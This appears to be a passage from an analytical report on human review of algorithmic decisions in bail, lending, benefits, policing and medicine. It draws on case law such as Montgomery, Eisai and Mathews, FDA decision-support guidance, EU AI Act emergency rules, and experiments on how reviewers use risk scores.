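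The result matters for bail scores because a wrong score can help produce evidence that it was right. If a high score leads to detention, and detention leads to a guilty plea, the conviction enters the defendant's record and raises his next score. Being refused a loan can also damage a person's finances, but it does not normally create a record that she failed to repay.

Some of the permanent effects of a wrongful arrest come from the law rather than the arrest itself. A state can delete the record of a dropped case automatically, as some American states do, or leave the innocent person to apply and pay a fee. It can also require police to notify every agency that received a false match. Automatic deletion and notification cannot undo time spent in a cell, so they do not replace a check before the arrest, but they reduce the later harm when that check misses a mistake.

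### Who decides what is reversible?

In Canada, the department that wants to use an AI system rates how reversible the system's effects are. The immigration department (IRCC) assessed two older tools for work permits. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) rated the stakes of the decisions as very high, which added four points to the score, and the impacts as "reversible", which added one. IRCC explained that refused applicants have 90 days to apply again and can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, that it approves many people it has refused before, and that the tools could only approve applications.

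The department gave similar reasons for the student system in 2025. But study permit extensions took 162 days on average at the time. If a second application took as long, a wrongly refused student could lose a term or more before anyone corrected the mistake.

The mismatch is plainer in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from PSPC, the federal pay department, which covers an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of public servants' pay cases. PSPC rated the impacts "likely reversible", because staff can amend an incorrect transaction, and "most likely to be brief". But it built the assistant for cases that had been open for more than 365 days, and an employee who has waited a year for her correct salary would not call the effect brief.

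The scoring rules add to the problem because a department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which keeps the level down when lasting effects are unknown. Departments must publish their assessments, and an expert must review systems from Level II upwards, so outsiders can object, but the people affected do not answer the question.

Letting legislators decide whether a harm can be undone, as Article 7(2) of the AI Act does for harm to fundamental rights, removes the conflict of interest but treats very different harms alike. A better test would rely on records of past corrections. A department that calls its refusals reversible could show how many wrongly refused people later got what they were owed, how long it took, and what they lost in the meantime. Canada's 2024 draft would have supplied some of this information, because it required departments to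 document complaints and human overrides and to make recourse "timely, effective, and easy to access". A hospital or police force could keep similar records, though the police would hear of few mistakes from people who never learned why they were stopped.

### Many small errors

Canada's questionnaire mainly covers a decision's effect on one person, which can hide a large total effect across many people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that handles a backlog of employment insurance claims lists requirements that allow software to make decisions without direct human involvement.

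If such a system wrongly classified 50,000 claims and each mistake cost the claimant C$300, claimants would lose C$15 million in total. Every error could be reversed, but only if someone noticed it. If one claimant in ten appealed successfully, the other 45,000 would never get their money back, and the error would be as final for them as if the law had allowed no appeal.

Whether many C$300 losses outweigh one irreversible error, such as a death after a missed alert, is a moral question that no scoring system can settle by adding points. Many people would say that no number of such losses outweighs a death. The law rarely has to weigh one against the other, because the two kinds of error need different safeguards. A reviewer who spends a minute on each claim is unlikely to catch a systematic C$300 error, and reviewing 50,000 claims properly could cost more than the money at stake. Testing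 a random sample would reveal the pattern, and an agency that finds one should correct every affected claim without waiting for appeals. When a patient's life depends on an alert, the safeguard has to work before the harm occurs, because a sample tested the next month would come too late to help her.

Many small errors can also do more harm together than they would separately. Australia's unlawful demands averaged about A$4,000, which an agency could easily refund to one person. But with 433,000 people affected, phone lines and tribunals could not keep up. Although the law made a correction available to everyone, most people got one only after a class action.

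## Should it matter who knows more?

A hospital's staff know more about medicine than its patients do, and its software may find patterns that its doctors cannot see. These are separate gaps in knowledge, although people often call both "opacity".

A patient, borrower or suspect who knows less than the decision-maker cannot tell whether someone has made a mistake, so they need an explanation and a way to challenge the result. A doctor or loan officer who knows less than the system they are reviewing cannot tell whether its output is wrong. Explaining the result to the patient does not help the reviewer, who needs competence and access to the basis of the output.

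A decision-maker may not understand a tool, and may know more than the person affected, but either gap can exist without the other. A nurse understands a chart that adds up points for pulse and breathing, while her patient may not. The person affected can also know more than the decision-maker, as when a man the police have flagged knows where he was last Tuesday and the officer does not. Wisconsin's written warnings to judges about the COMPAS score closed neither gap.

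### What a doctor has to tell a patient

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. The babies of diabetic mothers tend to have broad shoulders, which can get stuck after the head has emerged. For women with diabetes the risk of this was 9 to 10 per cent, but her consultant did not mention it. The risk that a baby would lose enough oxygen to suffer brain damage or die was under 0.1 per cent, and the consultant believed that women who heard about it would all ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. It took the consultant twelve minutes to deliver him, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy.

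The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery. They applied the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 English case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Some expert witnesses would also have kept quiet about the risk.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the patient and stopped using the *Bolam* test for advice about risks. The size of a risk and the treatments available are medical questions, but the patient decides whether to take the risk, and may do so for reasons unrelated to medicine. The judges added that doctors disclose different amounts because they disagree about how much respect patients are due, which medical training does not settle.

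Doctors must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The probability of a risk does not by itself determine whether it is material. The patient also has to be able to understand the explanation, so a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature. The duty has exceptions for patients who prefer not to know, for disclosure that would seriously harm the patient's health, and for urgent treatment of someone who cannot decide.

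*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies this to software under English law. Berz argues that patients need not understand how a model works, just as they need not understand how a drug acts on the body, but that they are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment. If doctors know that a system performs worse for a patient's group, the higher chance of a wrong diagnosis may be a material risk. Berz thinks the position may be different if nobody has tested the system on that group and no weakness is known. That distinction would favour hospitals that avoid testing, but a National Health Service (NHS) trust that left its software untested could still breach its equality duty, as the Welsh police did in *Bridges*.

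The reasoning in *Montgomery* carries over to lending better than the duty it places on doctors does. A bank's statisticians are the best judges of whether late payments predict default, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what a refused applicant may learn. The European Court of Justice took a similar view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when it required an explanation that an ordinary person can follow. But a patient hears about the risk before making the decision herself. A borrower usually hears the reasons after the lender has decided, and a suspect is never asked to agree. For borrowers and suspects, an explanation is useful mainly for challenging the decision.

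### A model that the other side can run

Some challengers, such as drug companies, can do much more with information than an ordinary patient can. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. It gave only limited approval to Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, based on a computer model of costs and benefits. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the company received a read-only copy of the model, so it could not change an assumption and run the model again.

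Suppose a drug costs £1,200 a year per patient, saves £400 in other care and adds 0.02 of a year in full health. The net cost is £800, so each extra year in full health costs £40,000. If the saving is £800 instead, the net cost falls to £400 and the cost of each extra year to £20,000. Anyone can do this sum by hand, but when a model has hundreds of linked assumptions, only someone who can run it can find out which ones determine the answer.

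In *R (Eisai Ltd) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to release a fully executable version of the model used in its appraisal. Lord Justice Richards did not think that an authority must disclose every significant document, but this model was central to the appraisal, and without a working copy the companies were at a significant disadvantage in challenging its reliability. He gave little weight to the two or three months that release might add to the process. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reported that the House of Lords refused to hear NICE's appeal and that NICE accepted that it must release working models on request.

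The ruling addresses the same problem as the Houston teachers' case, in which even an expert could not reproduce the secret scores. But it concerned a public consultation with well-resourced companies, and courts have not extended it to everyone. The Court of Appeal distinguished it in 2009, when easyJet complained about a consultation on charges at Gatwick airport. In 2010 a High Court judge considered *Eisai* in *Savva*, a dispute about how a London council set an elderly woman's care budget. She won because the council had not given adequate reasons for the sum, but she did not receive a working copy of its method.

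The difference between the two results makes sense. A woman who wants to know whether her budget will pay for enough care needs to see the hours and hourly rates behind it. A working copy of the model would help her only if a charity or an expert could test it on her behalf. The same system could therefore come with a plain explanation for each person and a working copy for a regulator, court expert or representative body. This would suit credit scoring and benefits. It would be riskier in fraud detection and policing, where people could use a working copy to learn how to avoid being flagged, so access might have to be limited to a court or regulator.

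### Software that a doctor can check

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applies a condition that deals directly with the gap between reviewer and system. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so that developers can sell it without the FDA's approval. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria:

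1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, on what data, and with what results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. The algorithm itself can be complex and proprietary. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients or their carers, so Congress in effect accepted a trained reader as a substitute for official testing. The same recommendation can therefore come from a regulated device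 when a patient reads it and from an unregulated program when a doctor does.

Giving someone information helps only if she can use it. Suppose software reads 1,000 patients' records, and ten of the patients have a tumour. It flags nine of those ten, but it also wrongly flags 50 of the other 990. It has found 90 per cent of the tumours, but only about 15 per cent of its flags are right (nine of 59). A doctor who is told only the first figure may think that a flagged patient almost certainly has a tumour. If she is told the second, she knows how often the flags are wrong, but not whether this patient's flag is wrong. To judge that, she needs the patient's own test results and some idea of which of them led to the flag.

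The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment on the first revision. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size. The main change is to the third criterion. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software could previously offer only a list of options. The FDA now says that it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical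 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that its overall approach to such software has not changed.

A good argument for allowing single recommendations is that adding poor options to a list helps nobody. But a doctor given a single drug name is only being asked to agree, whereas a list would show her what she would be rejecting. She also has to trust the developer's view that no other option was appropriate, which is one of the things she is supposed to review. The change therefore makes the fourth criterion more important.

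The phrase "rely primarily" is close to the European Court's "draws strongly", but the FDA considers what the software is intended to make possible, whereas the Court considered what banks actually did with the score. A program could give doctors everything they need to review its advice, and that advice could still be decisive on a ward where nobody has time to review it.

Neither lending nor policing has a rule quite like the FDA's, and both could benefit from one. A loan officer who receives only a number would have no basis for reviewing it. A police officer with a face recognition match is somewhat better placed, since she can compare the two photographs herself.

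### Following or rejecting the software's advice

Doctors who review AI output can be sued for getting it wrong. The *Bolam* test still governs diagnosis and treatment in England, though *Bolitho* (1997) added that the medical opinion supporting the doctor must stand up to logical scrutiny. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) interprets it to mean that *Bolam* still applies and that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which they cannot pass to their software suppliers.

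American malpractice law similarly compares a doctor with competent colleagues. On the traditional view, a doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability whatever the software recommended, and one who departs from standard care to follow the software's recommendation risks liability. Scholars feared that this would discourage doctors from following good but unusual recommendations.

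Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues tested that fear in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American adults, who stood in for jurors.

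| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | Dose given | Traditional view of liability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | Unlikely | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | Likely | 4.74 |
| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | Likely | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | Unlikely | 5.03 |

Two of these doctors gave the non-standard dose, and the one whose software had recommended it scored 0.42 points higher. When the software recommended the non-standard dose, participants rated following it and refusing it about equally. The researchers also asked 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The hospital doctors rated a colleague who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31.

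So AI advice seems to give a doctor some protection, which is reassuring for hospitals that want staff to use good software. But the doctor who overruled standard advice got the worst ratings, which is a concern for anyone who relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. These ratings were responses to a short written story, though, not verdicts after days of evidence. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes another mock-jury study, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice with AI assistance instead of once. A record of careful work may therefore protect even a doctor who wrongly disagrees with the AI.

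Berz argues that a doctor should not be liable merely for rejecting advice from a system that outperforms the average doctor, because it may not outperform that particular doctor with that patient. She would expect doctors to follow the advice, or explain why they did not, only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it for that use, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who follows an endorsed tool would ordinarily be acting reasonably, unless the doctor used it outside its intended scope or ignored other evidence against its recommendation.

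The most debatable requirement is that the doctor can understand the recommendation. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work, and a patient might choose an accurate system that cannot explain itself over a less accurate doctor who can. Berz answers that drug trials follow clear standards of safety and efficacy, which AI validation does not yet do. Her argument will weaken if AI validation comes to follow such standards. American law may also give more weight to evidence that a tool works. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law invites courts to weigh evidence-based guidelines even where common practice lags behind them (Medical Economics, 2025). Failing to use a proven tool could then become negligent before most doctors have adopted it.

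Sokol reported in a September 2026 article that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites the article.

### When experts need less procedure

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought that specialists' medical reports were more reliable than the testimony that often decided welfare cases. It therefore expected that holding a hearing before ending disability benefits would prevent fewer mistakes than holding one before ending welfare.

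The Court went further in *Parham v. J. R.* (1979). Georgia allowed parents to commit their children to state mental hospitals, and a lower court had required a formal hearing. The Supreme Court agreed that the risk of error called for a neutral factfinder, but held that a doctor on the hospital's staff could fill that role. It reasoned that whether a child is ill and would benefit from treatment is a medical question, which a hearing would leave to a judge without medical training. The Court cited studies in which commitment hearings averaged 3.8 or 9.2 minutes. It also noted that hospital psychiatrists could spend only 47 per cent of their time on direct patient care, and that hearings would reduce this further.

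A hospital could cite *Parham* in defence of triage software whose results a nurse confirms, but the Court required the doctor to be free to judge independently, to consult all the usual sources, to interview the child, and to have the authority to refuse admission. It also required periodic independent review. These requirements are close to the conditions for meaningful human involvement. The Court trusted a person who had examined the child, and a reviewer who approves a score without examining anyone has not used the expertise that justified that trust. The figures on short hearings support the same point, since a doctor who spends four minutes on a case is not obviously a better decision-maker than a judge who spends the same time.

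There are also reasons to resist the argument even when the expert examines the person. The patient or child cannot easily see an expert's mistake, so the knowledge gap is a reason for an outside check. Tiano (2021) points out in *Parham v. J. R.*, a critical note on the case, that the doctor worked for the hospital and that his certificate was enough for admission even if the minor strenuously objected. Justice Brennan, who dissented in part, would have required a hearing soon after admission. In *Addington v. Texas*, decided the same year, the Court also said that diagnosis depends on experts, yet it required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit an adult against his will.

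How much to leave to an expert's judgement depends a lot on whose interests the expert serves. A doctor is supposed to want what is good for the patient, so it is safer to leave more to the doctor. A lender's interests conflict with a refused applicant's, and a police officer's with a suspect's. Medicine has such conflicts too. The judges in *Montgomery* observed that the treatment on offer depends partly on managers' budget decisions. When software rations beds or helps an insurer decide how long to pay for a nursing home, the patient needs about as much protection as a benefits claimant.

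### Doctors, loan officers, benefit advisers and police officers

The people who review scores in different fields work under very different duties. The table describes the usual position in England.

| Reviewer | Personal licence | What the file usually contains | What someone harmed by a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Required, and the regulator can withdraw it | Symptoms, findings, reasons and treatment | Sue for negligence |
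| Loan officer | Usually none for ordinary consumer loans, though the lender needs authorisation | Application, credit data and outcome | Complain to an ombudsman, or sue over unlawful discrimination |
| Benefit adviser | None | Claim, evidence and decision | Appeal to a tribunal, but rarely win damages |
| Police officer | None like a doctor's, though forces cannot rehire officers on a national barred list | Grounds for a search or arrest, but sometimes nothing about a brief stop | Complain, or sue the force for unlawful detention |

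The details differ in other countries. In the United States, most states certify police officers and can withdraw certification, and mortgage loan officers must be licensed or registered.

A medical licence is evidence that a doctor can judge a patient's condition, but not that she understands AI software. A regulator can still act if she misuses it. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, HSJ (2026) found. Two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation. A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) said some American states have also made the clinician ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting an AI recommendation. That gives the patient someone to hold to account, but it may be unfair to a doctor who cannot check the tool her hospital bought.

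A medical record can also contain evidence that did not come from the software, such as a nurse's observations, which a court can later compare with the score. A loan file is mostly the data that went into the score, so it can show a wrong entry but seldom what the officer thought. Berz wants doctors to record how they accepted, modified or rejected an AI output, and argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. A duty to record reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing would be worth extending to benefit advisers and police officers.

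Liability affects which way a reviewer leans when unsure. A doctor has some reason to worry about both missing an illness and treating a patient needlessly, because she can be sued for either. A bad loan costs the bank money, while a wrongful refusal costs it only the profit on one customer, who rarely finds out that the refusal was wrong. A police officer who ignores a flag on a man who then attacks someone will face hard questions. If she stops an innocent man, she will usually face none, even though English law puts the burden on the police to justify detaining him. Loan officers and police officers therefore have more reason than doctors to agree with a score that counts against someone. They also have less information of their own with which to dispute it.

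## Should urgency loosen the rules or tighten them?

A reviewer needs time as well as knowledge, and an emergency may leave no time for review. American medical regulators and European legislators have responded to this problem in opposite ways. In the United States, software meant for time-critical medical decisions is regulated more closely than similar software for slower ones. In the European Union, police normally need permission to use live face recognition but may start without it in urgent cases.

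### Medical alerts that nobody has time to check

The FDA's January 2026 guidance says that the American exemption for software that a clinician can check does not cover software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis of its advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias.

The FDA's examples show that urgency can determine whether software is regulated. A program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape regulation. The same program becomes a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their FDA briefing slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Software that chooses a treatment route for chronic back pain can also escape regulation, but not if the pain comes from a recent injury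 that may need immediate treatment. Alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are regulated devices, as are programs that watch hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. The FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations does not exempt any of these urgent uses.

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's point about automation bias is based on one paper from 2004. The evidence is thin for a rule with such wide effects. But the rule still lets doctors use software for urgent decisions, and requires someone to examine it before they have to trust it.

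The FDA (2026) cleared one such sepsis alert, made by the company Bayesian Health, on 30 April 2026, nearly fourteen months after receiving the application on 6 March 2025, according to the agency's device database. The company tested the alert on 7,732 hospital visits and stays. The alert flagged 185 of the 233 that involved sepsis within a day of onset, or 79.4 per cent, and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. Only 11.7 per cent of its individual flags were correct. It fell short of the company's own target for the share of sepsis cases caught, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole.

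### Face recognition before a judge has agreed

The EU's AI Act bans the police from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places, with three exceptions. The police may use them to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law that allows such use.

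Even then, a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. Article 5(3), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the police start at once in an emergency but requires them to request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

Other conditions still apply during an emergency. The police may postpone entering the system in the EU's register, but the Act has no similar exception for assessing the system's impact on fundamental rights. They also may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output.

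The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different mistakes. The FDA wants to know whether an alert is accurate. The judge decides whether the police had good enough reason to scan a crowd for a particular person, and can approve the search without knowing whether the software picked out the right person. A legislature could therefore let the police start scanning before a judge approves and still require tested software. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would require some of this testing, but they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

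### Seizing the poultry first

American courts have long allowed the state to act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and demanded them for destruction. The company refused, arguing that it had a right to a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the food might reach customers before a hearing took place. But the owner could sue afterwards, and if the poultry had been wholesome, whoever destroyed it would have to pay.

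*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) applied the idea to drivers. Massachusetts suspended licences for 90 days, without a prior hearing, when drivers refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The Court used the *Mathews* balancing test and upheld the law five to four. Its reasons were road safety, the low risk of error when a police officer reports a refusal he saw himself, and the driver's right to a hearing on the day he handed in his licence.

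The later hearing must, among other things, come soon enough to matter. In *Barry v. Barchi*, decided the same day as *Montrym*, New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but it ruled for him because the state's law did not ensure a hearing before he had served the whole suspension. After an arrest without a warrant, a judge must generally decide within 48 hours whether the police had sufficient grounds.

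How long the state may wait also depends on how likely the first decision is to be wrong. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let regulators suspend a bank president facing criminal charges and take up to 90 days to hear and decide his case. A grand jury had already found grounds for the charges, so an independent body had examined the evidence before the suspension.

A risk score is a poor substitute for a grand jury or an officer's own observation. If a state suspended people's licences on a flag that was right only 12 times in 100, *Mallen* would suggest a hearing within days, and *Montrym* might not permit the suspension at all. Saving money is also a weak reason for haste. In *Goldberg*, the Court made New York hold hearings before it stopped welfare payments, despite the cost.

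The right to sue afterwards has weakened since 1908. American officials can now often claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. An officer who follows a faulty program may well be immune, since few courts have ruled on such programs. The state can then still act at once, but it no longer has to pay if it was wrong, as it did under the old bargain.

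### When is a check worth the wait?

A simple sum helps to decide whether someone should review an output before anyone acts on it. Let *e* be the chance that the output is wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *H* the harm that catching it averts, and *D* the cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time. Reviewing 100 outputs catches 100 × *e* × *c* errors and saves *H* each time, but costs *D* all 100 times. Review before action therefore pays when

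*e* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

These variables roughly correspond to the *Mathews* factors. *H* stands for the private interest, *e* and *c* for the risk of error and the value of more procedure, and *D* for the government's interest in avoiding that procedure. *H* is larger when an error can't be undone.

The figures in the table are invented, except that the patient alert's error rate is close to that of the Bayesian Health flags.

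| Output | *e* | *c* | *H* | *e* × *c* × *H* | *D* | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | 10% | 40% | €2,000 | €80 | €30 | Yes |
| Patient alert | 88% | 50% | €10 | €4.40 | €4,800 | No |
| Police stop, suspected shoplifter | 50% | 50% | €500 | €125 | €50 | Yes |
| Police stop, suspected knife attacker | 50% | 50% | €500 | €125 | €5,000 | No |

A wrongly refused borrower pays €2,000 more for a loan elsewhere, while having a loan officer review the refusal costs €30 in staff time. The refusal can wait a day, so the review is easily worth its cost.

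Suppose a doctor at a screen has to approve each patient alert before a nurse goes to the bed, and this takes half an hour. A wrong alert only leads to a needless visit, which costs about €10. But 12 alerts in 100 are right, and CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8 per cent. If half an hour lowers a sepsis patient's chance of survival by 4 percentage points and a life is worth €1 million, the delay costs an average of 0.12 × 0.04 × €1,000,000, or €4,800, per alert. That probably overstates the cost, since many flagged patients are not yet so ill. But even a hundredth of it, €48, is more than ten times what the check would save.

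An alert that is usually wrong can still deserve an immediate response, because a nurse checks the patient before anyone gives strong drugs. Medical Device Network reports that in an earlier study of the Bayesian Health system, patients were 18 per cent less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded promptly to its alerts. Doctors may have responded faster for some kinds of patients than for others, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

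The calculation gives the opposite result for patients the system does not flag. In the FDA study, 48 of the 6,763 visits and stays without a timely flag involved sepsis, or 0.7 per cent. If an ordinary round catches 30 per cent of such cases and catching each one is worth €100,000, the round is worth about €210 per patient. It costs perhaps €10 of a nurse's time and delays nothing.

The two police stops involve the same software and officer. In each, she can spend two minutes comparing photographs, with a 5 per cent chance that the man disappears meanwhile. If he is a shoplifter, losing him costs €1,000, so the delay costs €50 on average. If he is about to stab someone, losing him costs €100,000, so the delay costs €5,000 on average. The check stops being worthwhile once losing him would cost more than €2,500, so a single rule for all police flags would be wrong for one of these stops.

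*D* measures the harm from waiting, not the seriousness of the crime. If the suspected attacker is asleep in a locked flat that officers have surrounded, waiting two minutes would do almost no harm, however dangerous he is.

The sum has limits. Someone has to assign a value to twenty minutes of an innocent man's liberty, and he loses that time while the public benefits from the speed. An average *e* also hides differences between groups. If the software is wrong 30 per cent of the time for white men and 70 per cent for Black men, a force that relies on the average will skip checks that Black men need. An officer still needs legal grounds for a stop, even when the sum favours one. The least certain figure is usually *c*, which researchers have had to measure by experiment.

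### Testing earlier and correcting later

If there is no time to check a decision on the spot, an organisation can still reduce the other terms in the calculation. Testing before use reduces *e*. Suppose the lender finds a fault in testing and fixes it, so that 3 per cent of refusals are wrong instead of 10. The value of reviewing a refusal then falls from €80 to €24. A review costs €30, so the lender can reasonably stop reviewing every refusal.

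Prompt correction reduces *H*. If the lender keeps the same software but gives refused applicants a second look within two days, a wrong refusal might cost €600 instead of €2,000. The value of reviewing every refusal first is again €24. The second look works only if applicants know about it and ask for it.

Hospital alerts depend mostly on checks made beforehand, because a correction the next morning is too late for a patient who deteriorates overnight. The FDA's stricter treatment of urgent software is therefore sensible. For the sepsis alert, the company also tested whether clinicians understood and could use the device, and it plans to monitor performance after sale, since the error rate may be different at a hospital whose patients differ from those at the four hospitals in the study.

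The drawback of stricter testing is delay. If the alert saves lives, patients went without that benefit during the fourteen months between application and clearance. A regulator could shorten the wait by letting a few hospitals use an alert under close supervision while its review continues.

In policing, checks before a stop can reduce false matches. For example, the software can be set to report only very close resemblances, though it will then miss more wanted people. Correcting an error after the stop begins can still prevent much of the harm, because a stop can be short. If the London officers who doubted the match with Shaun Thompson had let him go when he showed his identity documents, the software's error would have harmed him much less.

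An organisation can also make the check faster. If a judge is on call at night and can approve a search by phone in ten minutes, the police will seldom need to start without approval. A government that doesn't provide such a judge is partly responsible for the urgency it uses to justify searching without approval.

### Who decides that a case is urgent?

Officials can abuse an emergency exception by calling almost anything urgent. The EU's legislators tried to prevent this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, the police may act without prior approval only when the need makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get it in time. They must keep their use of the system to the minimum necessary and explain why they could not ask earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that they also cannot avoid the rule by adding a short delay and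 calling the system retrospective.

These limits depend on someone enforcing them. Recital 35 is in the Act's preamble, which is not binding. The annual reports on live identification must give the number of decisions authorities made on requests and their results, but the Act does not expressly require a separate count of urgent starts. Without that count, outsiders could not notice a police force that calls nine uses in ten urgent. Deleting the data after a refusal does not undo a stop that officers have already made. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action under them.

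American courts have sometimes examined whether a case was really urgent. The Court was lenient in the Chicago case, even though the poultry was in cold storage and could have kept for a while. It was stricter in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). The federal government had seized a man's house in Hawaii without warning, more than four years after police found drugs there. The Court ruled that he should have had notice and a hearing first, because a house cannot be moved. For software, a judge can likewise ask what would probably have happened during the time the check would have taken.

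The FDA's rule instead tempts developers to deny that their software is urgent, because urgent software is regulated. The Covington lawyers note that the agency has still not defined when a decision is time-critical, so a developer might describe a warning about what may happen tonight as a general estimate of risk. This is easier to catch than a false claim of emergency, because the FDA can check the product's description to see how quickly staff are meant to respond.

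Rules for the police could borrow from this by requiring a fuller review of every urgent start than of an ordinary request, publishing how many there were, and notifying the people stopped once that was safe. Calling a case urgent would then bring extra work as well as extra freedom. Officers would still use the exception when a child was missing, but they would have less reason to use it because the paperwork was late.

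## Does human review work equally well in every field?

Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how many of the software's errors reviewers catch. Most rules on AI decisions are based on the assumption that reviewers catch a fair share, whether they work in a bank or a hospital. Few researchers have measured this, and fewer still have run the same experiment in two fields. The direct comparisons date from before 2025 and used simple scores, so the software in them is outdated, but they are still the best evidence on whether people treat a defendant's score the same way as a borrower's.

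### One experiment on bail and on loans

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested laypeople recruited online, 1,156 on pretrial release and 732 on loans. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated, in steps of 10 per cent, either the risk that a defendant would be rearrested or miss court if released, or the risk that a borrower would default. Some participants saw only the profiles, while others also saw a software prediction.

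Green and Chen knew what had happened to each person, so they could score every estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Someone who estimated an 80 per cent risk of default scored 0.96 if the borrower defaulted (1 − 0.2²) and 0.36 if the borrower repaid (1 − 0.8²).

| Who made the estimate | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
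| People who saw the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made an estimate, then saw the score and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The order is the same in both fields. The score helped people, but people with the score did worse than the score alone.

Unaided participants' marks were hardly better than the 0.75 they would have earned by answering "50 per cent" every time. Answering "30 per cent" for everyone would have earned about 0.78 on the defendants and 0.81 on the borrowers, because 32 per cent of the defendants and 26 per cent of the borrowers had the bad outcome. The score may therefore have helped participants more by correcting a general overestimate of risk than by helping them tell one case from another.

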